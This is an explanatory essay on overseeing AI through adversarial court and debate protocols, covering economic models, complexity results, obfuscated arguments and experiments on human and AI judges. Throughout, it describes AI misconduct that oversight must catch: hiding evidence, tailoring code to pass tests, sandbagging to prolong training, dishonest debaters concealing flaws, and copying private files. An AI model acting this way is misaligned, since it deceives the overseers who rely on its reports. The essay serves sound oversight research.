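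In an invented example, a search for evidence on one side uses up 1 point and succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the search on the other side. A single investigator earns a reward only if the evidence points one way, which happens 30% of the time with one search and 42% with two. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the reward must be at least 8.3 points to make it worthwhile. Now suppose two advocates do one search each, and each earns a reward only when its own side wins. Each wins 21% of the time and would never win without searching, so a reward of 4.8 points is enough. On average, the developer gives out 3.5 points to the single investigator, or 2 points in total to the two advocates.

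If each search succeeds 60% of the time, the single investigator earns its reward 60% of the time after one search but only 48% of the time after two, so no reward, however large, will make it do both searches. The two advocates would each need a reward of only 4.2 points to do one search.

The saving matters less for AI than for human investigators, because reward points cost a developer nothing. The second case matters more, because training would steer the investigator away from the second search, and larger rewards would only strengthen that effect. An investigator that did find evidence on both sides could also hide the evidence for one side and collect the reward for a clear case.

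A developer might avoid all this by rewarding the evidence rather than the verdict. *Partisan Advocates*, a later study in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the theory to contracts that depend on the information provided and still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents. With AI there is a further problem, because somebody has to decide which evidence deserves a reward, and the investigator gains by submitting unnecessary material.

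### What the Judge should make of silence

If the Defence offers no evidence, the Agent may be guilty, or even a diligent advocate may have failed to find evidence of its innocence. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. He finds that hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. This is because an arbitrator who hears both parties can place the burden of proof on one of them, so that party loses if neither side proves its case.

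As a simplified example of how this can help, suppose 100 Agents are accused and half are guilty. The Police can prove the guilt of 80% of the guilty Agents, or 40, and the Defence can prove the innocence of 30% of the innocent ones, or 15. Of the remaining 45 Agents, for whom neither side has proof, 10 are guilty and 35 are innocent.

The Judge makes 10 mistakes by acquitting all 45 if the burden of proof is on the Police, and 35 by convicting them all if it is on the Defence. An arbitrator who investigates alone and discovers the truth 55% of the time, the average of the two rates, also has 45 unresolved cases. But about half of these Agents are guilty, so the arbitrator will make 22 or 23 mistakes whether it acquits or convicts them all.

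The burden of proof therefore belongs on the side that would be more likely to have proof if it were right, because its failure to produce any is stronger evidence against it. Exceptions can be justified. In the example, the Judge should convict the 45 only if letting a guilty Agent go does more than 3.5 times as much harm as punishing an innocent one.

In this simplified version, opposed advocates lose their advantage over the lone arbitrator if both sides are equally likely to have proof. In a working-paper version of the article, Shin (1996) attributes the advantage to increasing returns. Each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

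For a coding agent, how likely each side is to have proof depends largely on the charge. If the charge is that a function gives wrong answers for some dates, the Police can try many dates and need only one failure to prove it. The Defence would have to show that the function is right for every date, so the burden of proof should fall on the Police. If the charge is that the Agent edited a test without permission, the Defence could easily produce a message granting permission if one existed, so its failure to do so counts against the Agent. A developer could set the burden separately for each kind of charge.

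A party may also stay silent because speaking is not worth the effort. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2016) models two opposed parties who know the true answer but must spend resources to disclose it. Each speaks only when the truth would move the decision far enough in its favour, so they typically never reveal everything. The decision-maker can sometimes do better by refusing to hear one of them, which puts the whole burden on the other. A developer who penalises long justifications to save the Judge's time should expect to lose some information, mostly in cases where it would not have changed the decision much.

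### A neutral magistrate

Under the inquisitorial procedure of many civil-law countries, a neutral magistrate directs the investigation and gathers the evidence for and against. The AI equivalent would be one investigator whose task is to report the truth. Apart from Shin's result, economic theory does not show that either the inquisitorial or the adversarial procedure is generally better.

*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) contrasts an adversarial system, in which the parties are better informed, with an idealised inquisitor, who is neutral. In the model, the adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while the inquisitor averages a sample. Neither method is always better.

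Emons and Fluet (2011), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, reach a similar conclusion by taking account of the cost of testimony. Suppose a court must set damages that are expected to be 100, and testifying costs a party 10. If the parties choose whether to testify, the defendant does so when the true figure is below 90 and the plaintiff when it is above 110. Otherwise, both stay silent and the court awards 100. An inquisitor must decide whether to hear testimony before learning the true figure, so cannot adjust to the case in this way. The adversarial procedure does better unless the inquisitor cares little about accuracy, and can save the whole cost by hearing nobody, or cares a great deal, and can order a party to testify every time.

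All of these models assume that the inquisitor is neutral. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI developers cannot assume this. To make an AI a neutral magistrate, they would have to reward truth-seeking directly in training, and nobody knows how to do that for questions whose answers people cannot check. The adversarial arrangement was meant to solve this problem.

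The objection is convincing where the developer can judge only how persuasive a report is, because training would then favour a magistrate that was skilled at leaving out awkward facts. Michael and colleagues saw the human equivalent when people questioned a single expert who might be defending a wrong answer. The questioners had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest expert in 52% of the cases they got wrong. However, the experimenters had told each expert which answer to defend, so the result does not show how an AI trained to be neutral would behave.

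Such training is possible to a degree. A developer can plant bugs in programs, ask the magistrate to find them, and reward it for accuracy. The AI need not be honest to begin with, but its accuracy on planted bugs must carry over to cases where nobody knows the answer. An AI that could tell the two kinds of case apart might be accurate only when the developer could check.

A court with an AI Judge faces a version of the same objection, because that Judge must be neutral too. But a court depends less on its Judge's neutrality than an inquisitorial system does on its magistrate's, because a person can reread a case and see whether the Judge weighed the evidence sensibly, whereas a magistrate can omit a fact that nobody else knows about. A lone investigator also doesn't have to be neutral if the Judge is expert enough to question it sceptically. The objection of Michael and colleagues is therefore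 strongest when the Judge knows much less than the AI, which is when a developer would most want a court.

### Unequal advocates and missing facts

Critics of adversarial litigation complain that skilful lawyers can win bad cases, and that American prosecutors usually have more money than the defence and better access to evidence. Such advantages can compound. *Information Gatekeepers*, by Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, models two adversaries who pay to gather public evidence. When the cost rises for one side, it gathers less and the other gathers more. Participants in a laboratory experiment behaved much as the theory predicted.

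Michael and colleagues reply that a developer can use the same AI model on both sides. This would be easier than fixing the problem in real courts, and the developer could also give both sides equal computing time. Critics of litigation also object to "trial by ambush", in which lawyers withhold evidence until the other side has no time to answer it. The four-role design makes this harder because the Police and the Defence see the same inputs and outputs.

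But two copies of a model also have the same blind spots. If the Police fails to notice that a function is correct only for the tested date, a second copy acting as the Defence will probably miss it too. Using systems with different histories and information, as Drexler prefers, would reduce this risk but make the contest less equal.

Some facts help neither side. For example, the specification might count days in a way that will cause errors in the developer's payroll. If the Agent followed the specification, this flaw has no bearing on its guilt, so neither advocate gains by mentioning it. A neutral magistrate might mention it, as might an ordinary AI assistant asked to review the project.

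Adding advocates can even leave the decision-maker less informed. In a model by the economist Jesse Shapiro, two interest groups recruit experts to represent them in the press, and their competition can reduce the information that reaches voters, especially when the economic stakes are large and scientists are likely to agree. In an AI court, one fluent argument on each side might similarly make a clear case look close.

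### Evidence that can be forged

The disclosure argument breaks down if the parties can invent facts. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can always make the right choice when opposed parties are well informed and misreporting is prohibitively difficult, but that misreporting is often feasible. Software work is a favourable setting because an ordinary program can compare two versions of a file or run a test again, so the judge doesn't have to take either advocate's word. In their experiment, Michael and colleagues used a simpler safeguard, a system that highlighted verbatim quotations from the source. The judge therefore knew that the words were genuine, but the system could not guarantee that the debater had chosen them fairly.

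Exaggeration does less harm than invention if the Judge can predict it. In a second version of the damages model, Emons and Fluet let the parties distort the figure, but larger distortions take more effort. A party that testifies always exaggerates, but the arbiter expects this and subtracts the right amount. If both parties testify, each exaggerates less than it would alone. The effort spent on distortion is wasted, but the arbiter still learns the true figure.

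This reasoning fits language models poorly. A human expert witness may charge more for a bigger lie, but a language model needs no more words to state a large falsehood than a small one. The developer can penalise lies that come to light, though this deters only the lies that the other side can expose.

The developer could also ask for evidence that is much easier for an honest Agent to produce than for a dishonest one. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, proposes a model of legal evidence in which how hard the evidence is to produce depends on how the person behaved. He concludes that evidence nobody can fake is unlikely to be the best choice even where it is available. For the working-day function, the Judge could demand its results on a thousand new dates. An Agent that wrote a correct function can supply them at once, but one that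 tailored its function to the test would have to compute the answers some other way, which is most of the work it had avoided.

### Winning by procedure

An advocate may also win by wearing the other side down, without improving its own case. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulated lawsuits between AI plaintiffs and defendants. The parties chose from 13 kinds of move, such as requesting documents, filing a motion or offering to settle. A program enforced the procedural rules, and a simulated judge ruled partly at random. The parties found sequences of moves that broke no rule but raised their opponents' costs or used up time.

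The simulation gives only weak evidence that AI advocates would discover such tactics unprompted. Only one of the four strategies was trained by reinforcement learning, and its reward included points for burdening the opponent. A simple hand-written strategy put the most pressure on opponents but had the lowest win rate, 25% with each settlement counted as half a win. The trained strategy won 74% while applying far less pressure, although it ranked near the bottom in a rating based on all the head-to-head games. Badhe writes that harsher sanctions reliably reduced the abuse, but the average abuse score was 24.6 with the mildest sanctions and 25.7 with the harshest. He did not compare the results with real court cases.

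The four-role design offers fewer moves, which leaves less room for such tactics. Even so, the Defence could contest every charge, or the Police could bring so many that the Judge stopped reading carefully. In human courts, long and expensive trials push people into plea bargains, sometimes against their interests. Michael and colleagues answer that AI systems can conduct lengthy arguments far more easily than lawyers can. That is true of the advocates, but a human Judge reads no faster, and some arguments may be too long for any person to check. A developer can cap the number of cases and the length of each argument, but caps tight enough to protect the Judge may also keep an honest advocate from presenting the decisive fact.

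## Disputes too long for the judge to check: the theory of debate

A cap on the length of arguments does less harm if the rules of the dispute lead the Judge to the decisive fact. Computer scientists who study debate try to design such rules, so that a Judge can settle a claim whose full proof is too long for it to read. They also try to work out what the two opposed AI systems must be capable of for the honest one to win.

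### Halving the dispute

Suppose an AI must count the working days in a period of 1,024 calendar days that starts on a Monday, ignoring public holidays. Its program goes through the days in order and adds one to a running total for each working day. The right answer is 732, but the AI reports 733 because the program counted one Saturday as a working day. A second AI, the critic, disputes the result, acting as the Police. The first AI, the claimant, defends its own work, so it is both the Agent and the Defence.

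So that the judge does not have to check all 1,024 days, the claimant must state its running total at the midpoint, day 512. The critic compares this with its own count and says which half contains the mistake. The claimant then states its total at the middle of that half, and the two continue in the same way.

| Round | Days in dispute | Midpoint | Claimant's total | True total | Critic chooses |
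|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1,024 | 512 | 366 | 366 | second half |
| 2 | 513–1,024 | 768 | 551 | 550 | first half |
| 3 | 513–768 | 640 | 459 | 458 | first half |
| 4 | 513–640 | 576 | 412 | 412 | second half |
| … | | | | | |
| 10 | 601–602 | 601 | 431 | 430 | first half |

After ten rounds only day 601 is left. The claimant has committed itself to a total of 430 after day 600 and 431 after day 601. The Judge looks at a calendar, sees that day 601 is a Saturday and rules for the critic.

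An honest critic that can do the count itself can always choose a half that contains a mistake. The two sides agree on the total at the start of the disputed period and disagree on the total at the end. If the claimant's midpoint total is wrong, the first half contains a mistake, and if it is right, the second half does. An honest claimant is also safe, because all its totals are true and the last step will be correct whichever halves the critic chooses. Doubling the length of the computation adds only one round, so a million steps take 20 rounds and a billion take 30.

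Irving and colleagues hope that ordinary arguments can work similarly. In their example, one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether that is true. It never hears about beaches or temperatures, because the debate follows a single line of argument. A debater that abandons its line, for instance by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. In a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, the critic would have to name the first mistake. It would thereby accept everything before that point, so it could not retreat from one objection to the next.

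### What a perfect debate could settle

To find out how far this method could go, Irving and colleagues used computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human Judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists generally treat such programs as practical, whereas a program whose running time doubles with each extra symbol soon becomes too slow to be useful.

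A polynomial-time Judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. If one AI can offer a solution, the Judge can also answer questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. If a second AI can then point out a flaw, the Judge can answer some harder questions, and each further reply lets it answer harder ones still. Irving and colleagues show that if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, and both debaters play optimally, the Judge can decide any question in PSPACE. This is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

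The claimant can win if it can choose an opening statement, and then further statements whatever the critic replies, so that the Judge's program outputs "yes" at the end. By a standard theorem, every question in PSPACE can be put in this form, which proves that a perfectly played debate answers it.

Counting prime numbers shows both the power of this result and its main weakness. Suppose the claimant states how many primes have at most 400 binary digits. The critic can challenge the count by halving the range 400 times. The Judge adds and subtracts the claimed counts, then tests whether one number is prime. But the critic must know the true count to choose the right half, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2²⁰⁰ steps to find it, which is more than any computer could perform.

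The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move, that the game is zero-sum, that the question has a definite answer, and that the Judge applies a fixed rule without error. In practice the debaters must also be about equally strong, or the stronger one may lie without being caught. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a sign that the Judge's weakness need not be what limits a debate.

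### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when the critic's computing power is limited too. A dishonest claimant can divide a false claim into parts so that at least one part must be false but neither side can tell which. The problem arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025).

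Their example is a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal the factors, and RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding them. The claimant nevertheless declares the number prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that this is false for at least one range, but it can't tell which without finding a factor, so it has to guess. The claimant then divides the chosen range into ten more, and the critic guesses again. The dispute will almost certainly end at a range that contains no factor, and the claimant will win.

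With halving, a critic that has to guess the location of a single false step among 1,024 finds it in one debate out of 1,024 on average, and training would reward the lie in the rest. Telling the Judge to believe any critic that insists there is a flaw somewhere would not make honesty the winning strategy either, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. This does not contradict the PSPACE theorem, since a debater with unlimited computing power could find the factors.

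### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) had already proposed one remedy, in which the claimant writes out every step of its reasoning in a form that a person could check. The critic points to a step that is wrong, and the Judge checks only that step. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is.

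This defeats the trick with the prime number. The claimant could no longer simply assert that a vast range contains no factor. It would have to write out the divisions that prove it, and there are far too many. If it wrote a shorter argument for the same false conclusion, at least one step would be wrong, and the critic could find the error by checking each step.

The judge can avoid reading the transcript by using cross-examination, which means questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. The copies have to give consistent answers, which is harder for a liar that wants to change its story in response to the critic's attack. With a language model, the developer can get the same effect by deleting the earlier messages and asking again.

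Using two AIs has a theoretical justification. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have known ways for a weak verifier to check the work of one very powerful prover. But these methods need a precise mathematical definition of the task, and the main theorems fail if the computation can consult a "black box", which answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can inspect. Human judgment is a black box in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make efficient checking possible again by having two provers compete.

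One example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost a company millions. Without debate, an expert would have to read the whole contract before approving it. In a doubly-efficient debate, the critic would direct the expert to a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

Human opinions also vary, so steps that rely on them can depend on chance. A dishonest claimant could then choose outcomes that each look plausible but together lead to a very unlikely conclusion. To prevent this, the protocol has each side supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. The fractional part of their sum determines the step's outcome, which is random if at least one side is honest.

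Suppose an AI, the claimant, reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as flawed. It has to predict what share of people would agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the critic challenges this step, the Judge asks human raters about the study, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

The number of ratings does not grow with the length of the review, but it could still be enormous, depending on how strongly the conclusion responds to small shifts in the raters' opinions. Even if a shift of one percentage point in their opinions moves the probability of the conclusion by at most one point, the constants in the published protocol require millions of ratings to settle a single challenge. Constants in proofs are usually larger than necessary, so a practical version could probably manage with far fewer ratings.

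A more serious limitation is that somebody must be able to write out the whole argument. For a large software change, the claimant would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Some work by very capable AI systems may have no explanation that people could follow, even with a lot of time. Halving had the advantage that the debaters expanded only the part in dispute.

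### Putting probabilities on the parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation* describes prover-estimator debate, which is designed to keep that advantage without requiring the critic to find the flaw. The claimant, now called the prover, divides its claim into a few sub-claims. The critic, now called the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim whose estimate it considers wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It divides that sub-claim in turn, and the process continues until the parts are small enough for a human to judge. If the prover was right about the direction of the error, it gains points in proportion to the error's size. Otherwise it loses points. The estimator's score is the negative of the prover's.

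Suppose the prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. The prover can win points only by finding an error in these probabilities. If it picks a sub-claim and says that 90% is too low, a human check will prove it right nine times out of ten, and it will gain 0.1 points each time. The tenth time it will lose 0.9. On average it gains nothing, and it does no better by saying that 90% is too high, so the estimator can stop the prover from gaining by the false sub-claim just by reporting its own uncertainty accurately.

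An estimator that lies does badly against an honest prover. If it calls a true claim improbable, it must also underrate some of the sub-claims, or the prover will win points for the inconsistency. The prover can follow the underrated sub-claims down to one that a human can check. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest prover wins more at the end than it lost in earlier rounds.

The estimator needs only to give the sub-claims probabilities that the prover cannot tell apart from the truth, which it can do without solving them. It finds these probabilities by practising against the prover and correcting them whenever the prover exploits an error. Brown-Cohen et al. prove that this takes only moderately more computation than the prover uses, as long as there are few sub-claims at each step. Their bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of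 sub-claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten.

An honest prover must be able to answer every sub-question itself, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts create only a small doubt about the whole. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ (rho) measures how sensitive the argument is.

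Suppose the claim is that most of 99 published studies find a drug effective, and 66 of them do. Someone would have to discredit 17 of the 66, about a quarter, to reverse the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 of the 99 studies were favourable, discrediting any one of them would reverse the majority, so ρ would be 50. An argument that needs all 1,024 of its steps to be right has a ρ of 1,024 if the prover presents them all at once.

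If a true claim has no stable argument, the honest prover loses. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors accept this because the Judge could not distinguish an honest but unstable argument from an obfuscated lie. They also think people should be suspicious of any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. That seems reasonable for medical evidence, but one wrong line can break a program, and one false step can ruin a proof. A coding agent would have to supply overlapping evidence, such as many tests that each cover some of the same behaviour, so that its case could hold even if a few tests were thrown out.

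The reward for honesty can also be very small. If ρ is 4 and the argument goes five levels deep, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average of only 1/4,096 of a point, in a game whose last round is worth up to one point. The estimator's probabilities must be accurate enough to keep a liar's gains below that, and the required computation grows with the square of the accuracy. The theory is also very recent. The definition of stability in an earlier preprint caused an error in its main theorem, and the version with the corrected definition dates from July 2026.

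### How much the Judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the Judge's work directly, as the smallest number of bits (0s or 1s) that the Judge must read from the question and the debate to be sure of the right answer. The paper calls this number debate query complexity.

For example, a computation might consist of 1,024 logical operations, each of which combines two bits into one. The claimant writes down the result of every operation, and the critic gives the number of one that is wrong. The judge can settle the dispute by reading 13 bits: 10 for this number, 1 for the claimed result and 2 for the inputs. The critic's ten choices in the halving game also amount to a 10-bit address, given one bit at a time. Halving takes more rounds, but the claimant doesn't have to write down every intermediate result.

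The number of bits the Judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation. For an input of a million bits, about 20 should be enough, and this holds for essentially all the problems that debate can settle. The Judge can't do much better, because fewer than 20 yes-or-no answers can't single out every one of a million positions, and a liar could hide a change where the Judge never reads. Letting the Judge choose positions at random saves at most a few bits.

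These figures count only the bits the judge reads, and a human might need an hour to decide whether a single bit is true. They also assume debaters with unlimited computing power. If a critic cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, it cannot give the flaw's location, so the 13 bits do not help.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, calculate how much is lost when nobody can find the flaw in an argument. In their protocol, the claimant divides its claim into parts and says which are true. If the argument is more sensitive than the rules allow, the critic objects and wins at once. Otherwise, the critic picks one part at random, with probabilities chosen to suit the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that part.

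If a claimant lies about the 99 drug studies and says that 66 are favourable, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. In general, when the claim in dispute is false, the critic picks a false part of it with a probability of at least 1/ρ in each round, and catches the lie after d rounds with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. The critic only has to understand how the parts support the whole, not which of them are false.

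Suppose ρ is 4 and the argument has five levels, with 99 sub-claims under every claim. One debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a lie. About 3,070 debates, each ending in one human judgment, would catch it with 95% probability, while checking every part at the lowest level would take 9.5 billion judgments. Debate helps much less when a 1,024-step argument is repeatedly split in half. Each claim then has two halves that must both be right, so ρ is 2, and there are ten levels. The chance of catching a flaw that nobody can locate is again 1 in 1,024, but there are only 1,024 steps to check, so the Judge might as well read them all.

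Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same decomposition if it can access people's judgments only by asking them questions. All theoretical work on debate so far treats human judgment this way. Further progress on arguments where every step has to be right would therefore need another assumption, such as that the claimant has too little computing power to hide a flaw perfectly.

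### What the theorems leave open

None of these results shows that training will produce honest debaters. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one starts lying again and wins. Training each debater against earlier versions of its opponent may help but is not guaranteed to. Real systems will also play imperfectly, and a strategy close to the best one might still include some lies.

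The type of equilibrium matters for training. Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first, as the Police does when it commits to an inspection rate. If the prover changes its strategy during training, the estimator has to adapt. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other side does, and they expect this to make training more stable. This is still a prediction, and most experiments in which developers have trained models by debate use simpler rules.

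The theorems also treat the Judge's answers as the standard of truth. Random errors do little damage, because several people can judge the same point and take a vote. An error that the judges share is much worse, because a debate can narrow to exactly the point they get wrong. If the Judge in the calendar example wrongly believed that Saturdays were working days, the critic could argue faultlessly for ten rounds, arrive at day 601, and the Judge would still rule for the claimant. A claimant that knew of this belief could build its false answers around Saturdays. Irving and colleagues worry in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate made people more accurate but had mixed effects on AI judges.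 How the doubly-efficient design behaves when the Judge is wrong about some kinds of question is an open problem.

Even with a correct Judge and successful training, debate would ensure honest answers only to the questions debated. A developer who asks whether the working-day function follows the specification will not learn that the Agent also copied a private file unless somebody asks about that too. For systems that act, Irving and colleagues suggest a separate debate about each action during training. Doubly-efficient debate also continues while people use the system, and users trust an output only if the critic raises no objection. Like the four-role design, it therefore depends less on the Agent's habits.

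Some guarantees also hold only on average. The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate limits the share of questions that the prover gets wrong, so a prover that is right 99% of the time could still be wrong where an error would do the most harm. Li and colleagues give a guarantee that applies to each question separately, but it still covers only answers. They mention that some AI systems that learned to cheat at programming went on to act dishonestly in unrelated settings. Honesty learned in debates might spread to other work in the same way, but only experiments could show whether it does.

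## The judge: how well people and weaker models decide

Even when a dispute comes down to a single checkable point, it can end badly if the Judge gets that point wrong. A reader commenting on *A Proposal for AI Alignment* raised a more basic objection. If the developer can build a Judge that reliably upholds human values, they can build the Agent the same way and don't need a Police or a Defence. If they can't, the Judge will need a second Judge to check it, the second will need a third, and so on.

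Arne B replied that nobody has to build the Judge, because it is a human whose time the court saves. An AI acts as the Judge only in an optional early stage of training, though Arne B conceded that the models might pretend to be less capable than they are to prolong that stage.

The reply ends the regress about values, but a human Judge with the right values can still get the facts wrong. A developer who only wants correct software may believe a persuasive but false explanation of what a function does. So the court also depends on a second claim, that deciding a contested case is easier than doing the work in dispute. This is clearly true of the argument over day 601, because someone who could never have written the program can see that the day is a Saturday. It is less clear when the last open point is whether one line of a proof follows from another. Researchers can test the claim by giving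 judges contested questions with known answers and counting how often they decide correctly.

### What debate has to beat

In most of these experiments the judge chooses between two answers, one of them right, so guessing gives 50%. Researchers compare debate with the judge deciding alone and with consultancy, in which one AI or person argues for one answer unopposed. The consultant usually defends the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case version of ordinary training on human ratings, because a real assistant may be right far more often. A win over consultancy therefore shows that an opponent protects the judge from a dishonest adviser, but not that two advocates are more useful than one fairly honest assistant.

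Experiments before 2025 gave mixed results, with debate helping mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues had people, mostly from a university debating team, argue about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read, apart from short passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, but accuracy did not differ when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, also hid the stories from the judges but used AI debaters chosen for their persuasiveness. AI judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they had no arguments to read. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried tasks in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. According to Carro and colleagues,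 debate on those tasks offered little over asking the judge directly, and could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

A developer can open any of a coding agent's files, but one with ten minutes to review ten thousand changed lines is in much the same position as a judge who isn't allowed to read the story. Advocates who quote the right passage help both in the same way. The 2026 experiments matter because they study judges who lack skill or knowledge rather than access.

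### People with something to unlearn

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people who start out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed will tend to accept the false statement that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it restricted an existing market. About half of the 507 participants held the wrong general belief about their topic. Each participant chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words.

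Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, although they became more confident. The debate group had started ten points lower, so part of its gain may reflect having more errors to correct. Another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question about the same topic. They got 58.4% right, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that the correction spreads to related beliefs. But the uncertainty range is 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing.

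An accuracy of 57.6% is low for a court. Suppose a Judge with that accuracy errs equally often about guilty and innocent Agents, so that it convicts 57.6% of the guilty and 42.4% of the innocent. A Police that gains one point for a conviction should then accuse everybody if it loses less than about 0.74 points for a failed accusation, and nobody if it loses more than about 1.36. The Police has a reason to distinguish guilt from innocence only if the penalty is between those values. With a Judge who is right 84% of the time, as in the debates of Michael and colleagues, the range is 0.19 to 5.25, which gives the developer far more room to discourage false accusations.

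A weak Judge could still be useful in training, where small advantages add up over many verdicts. If a debater gains one point for winning and loses one for losing, then with the Judge that is right 57.6% of the time, an honest debater gains 0.15 points per debate on average and a dishonest one loses the same amount. But this holds only if the Judge's errors are random, because training would reward lying on any kind of question the Judge consistently gets wrong.

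The developer might do better to act only on verdicts the Judge is confident in. Carro and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Across both the people who read debates alone and those who later discussed them in groups, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the total. The developer would need another way to settle the remaining cases, and if unsettled cases count as acquittals, the Defence gains by leaving the Judge confused. The usefulness of confidence also depends on the procedure, since the consultants raised it without making anyone more accurate. Michael and colleagues found that their judges, too, were overconfident when they felt most certain.

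Judges sometimes err by deciding too soon. In a third of the wrong verdicts in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters could not answer the reasoning that decided the case. The scoring may have encouraged this, because each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. A court could prevent such errors by requiring one more round whenever the Judge has just changed sides. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which was the debater's failure rather than the judge's. More capable debaters should make this mistake less often.

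### Weaker models as judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so developers would like an AI to decide most cases. The Judge would have to be weaker than the systems on trial, or it would be as hard to trust as they are. Carro and colleagues had eight such models judge their debates. The table gives the results for six of them when they were not told what to believe.

| AI judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant? |
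|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

The five larger models answered questions on these subjects more accurately before the debate than people did after it, probably because the facts were in their training data. They had little to gain from hearing both sides, and one side always argued for something false. Such arguments can badly mislead a judge, as they did the small Gemma model, whose accuracy fell from moderate before the debate to about chance after it.

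The team instructed some AI judges to hold the true general belief and others the false one, so that some would start out wrong. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 more entrenched. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. A consultant had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy to 75% with true beliefs and raising it from 11% to 21% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved more like the human participants, and its accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because each model was told to answer sincerely from its assigned point of view, but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may only have been following the instruction to answer from that point of view.

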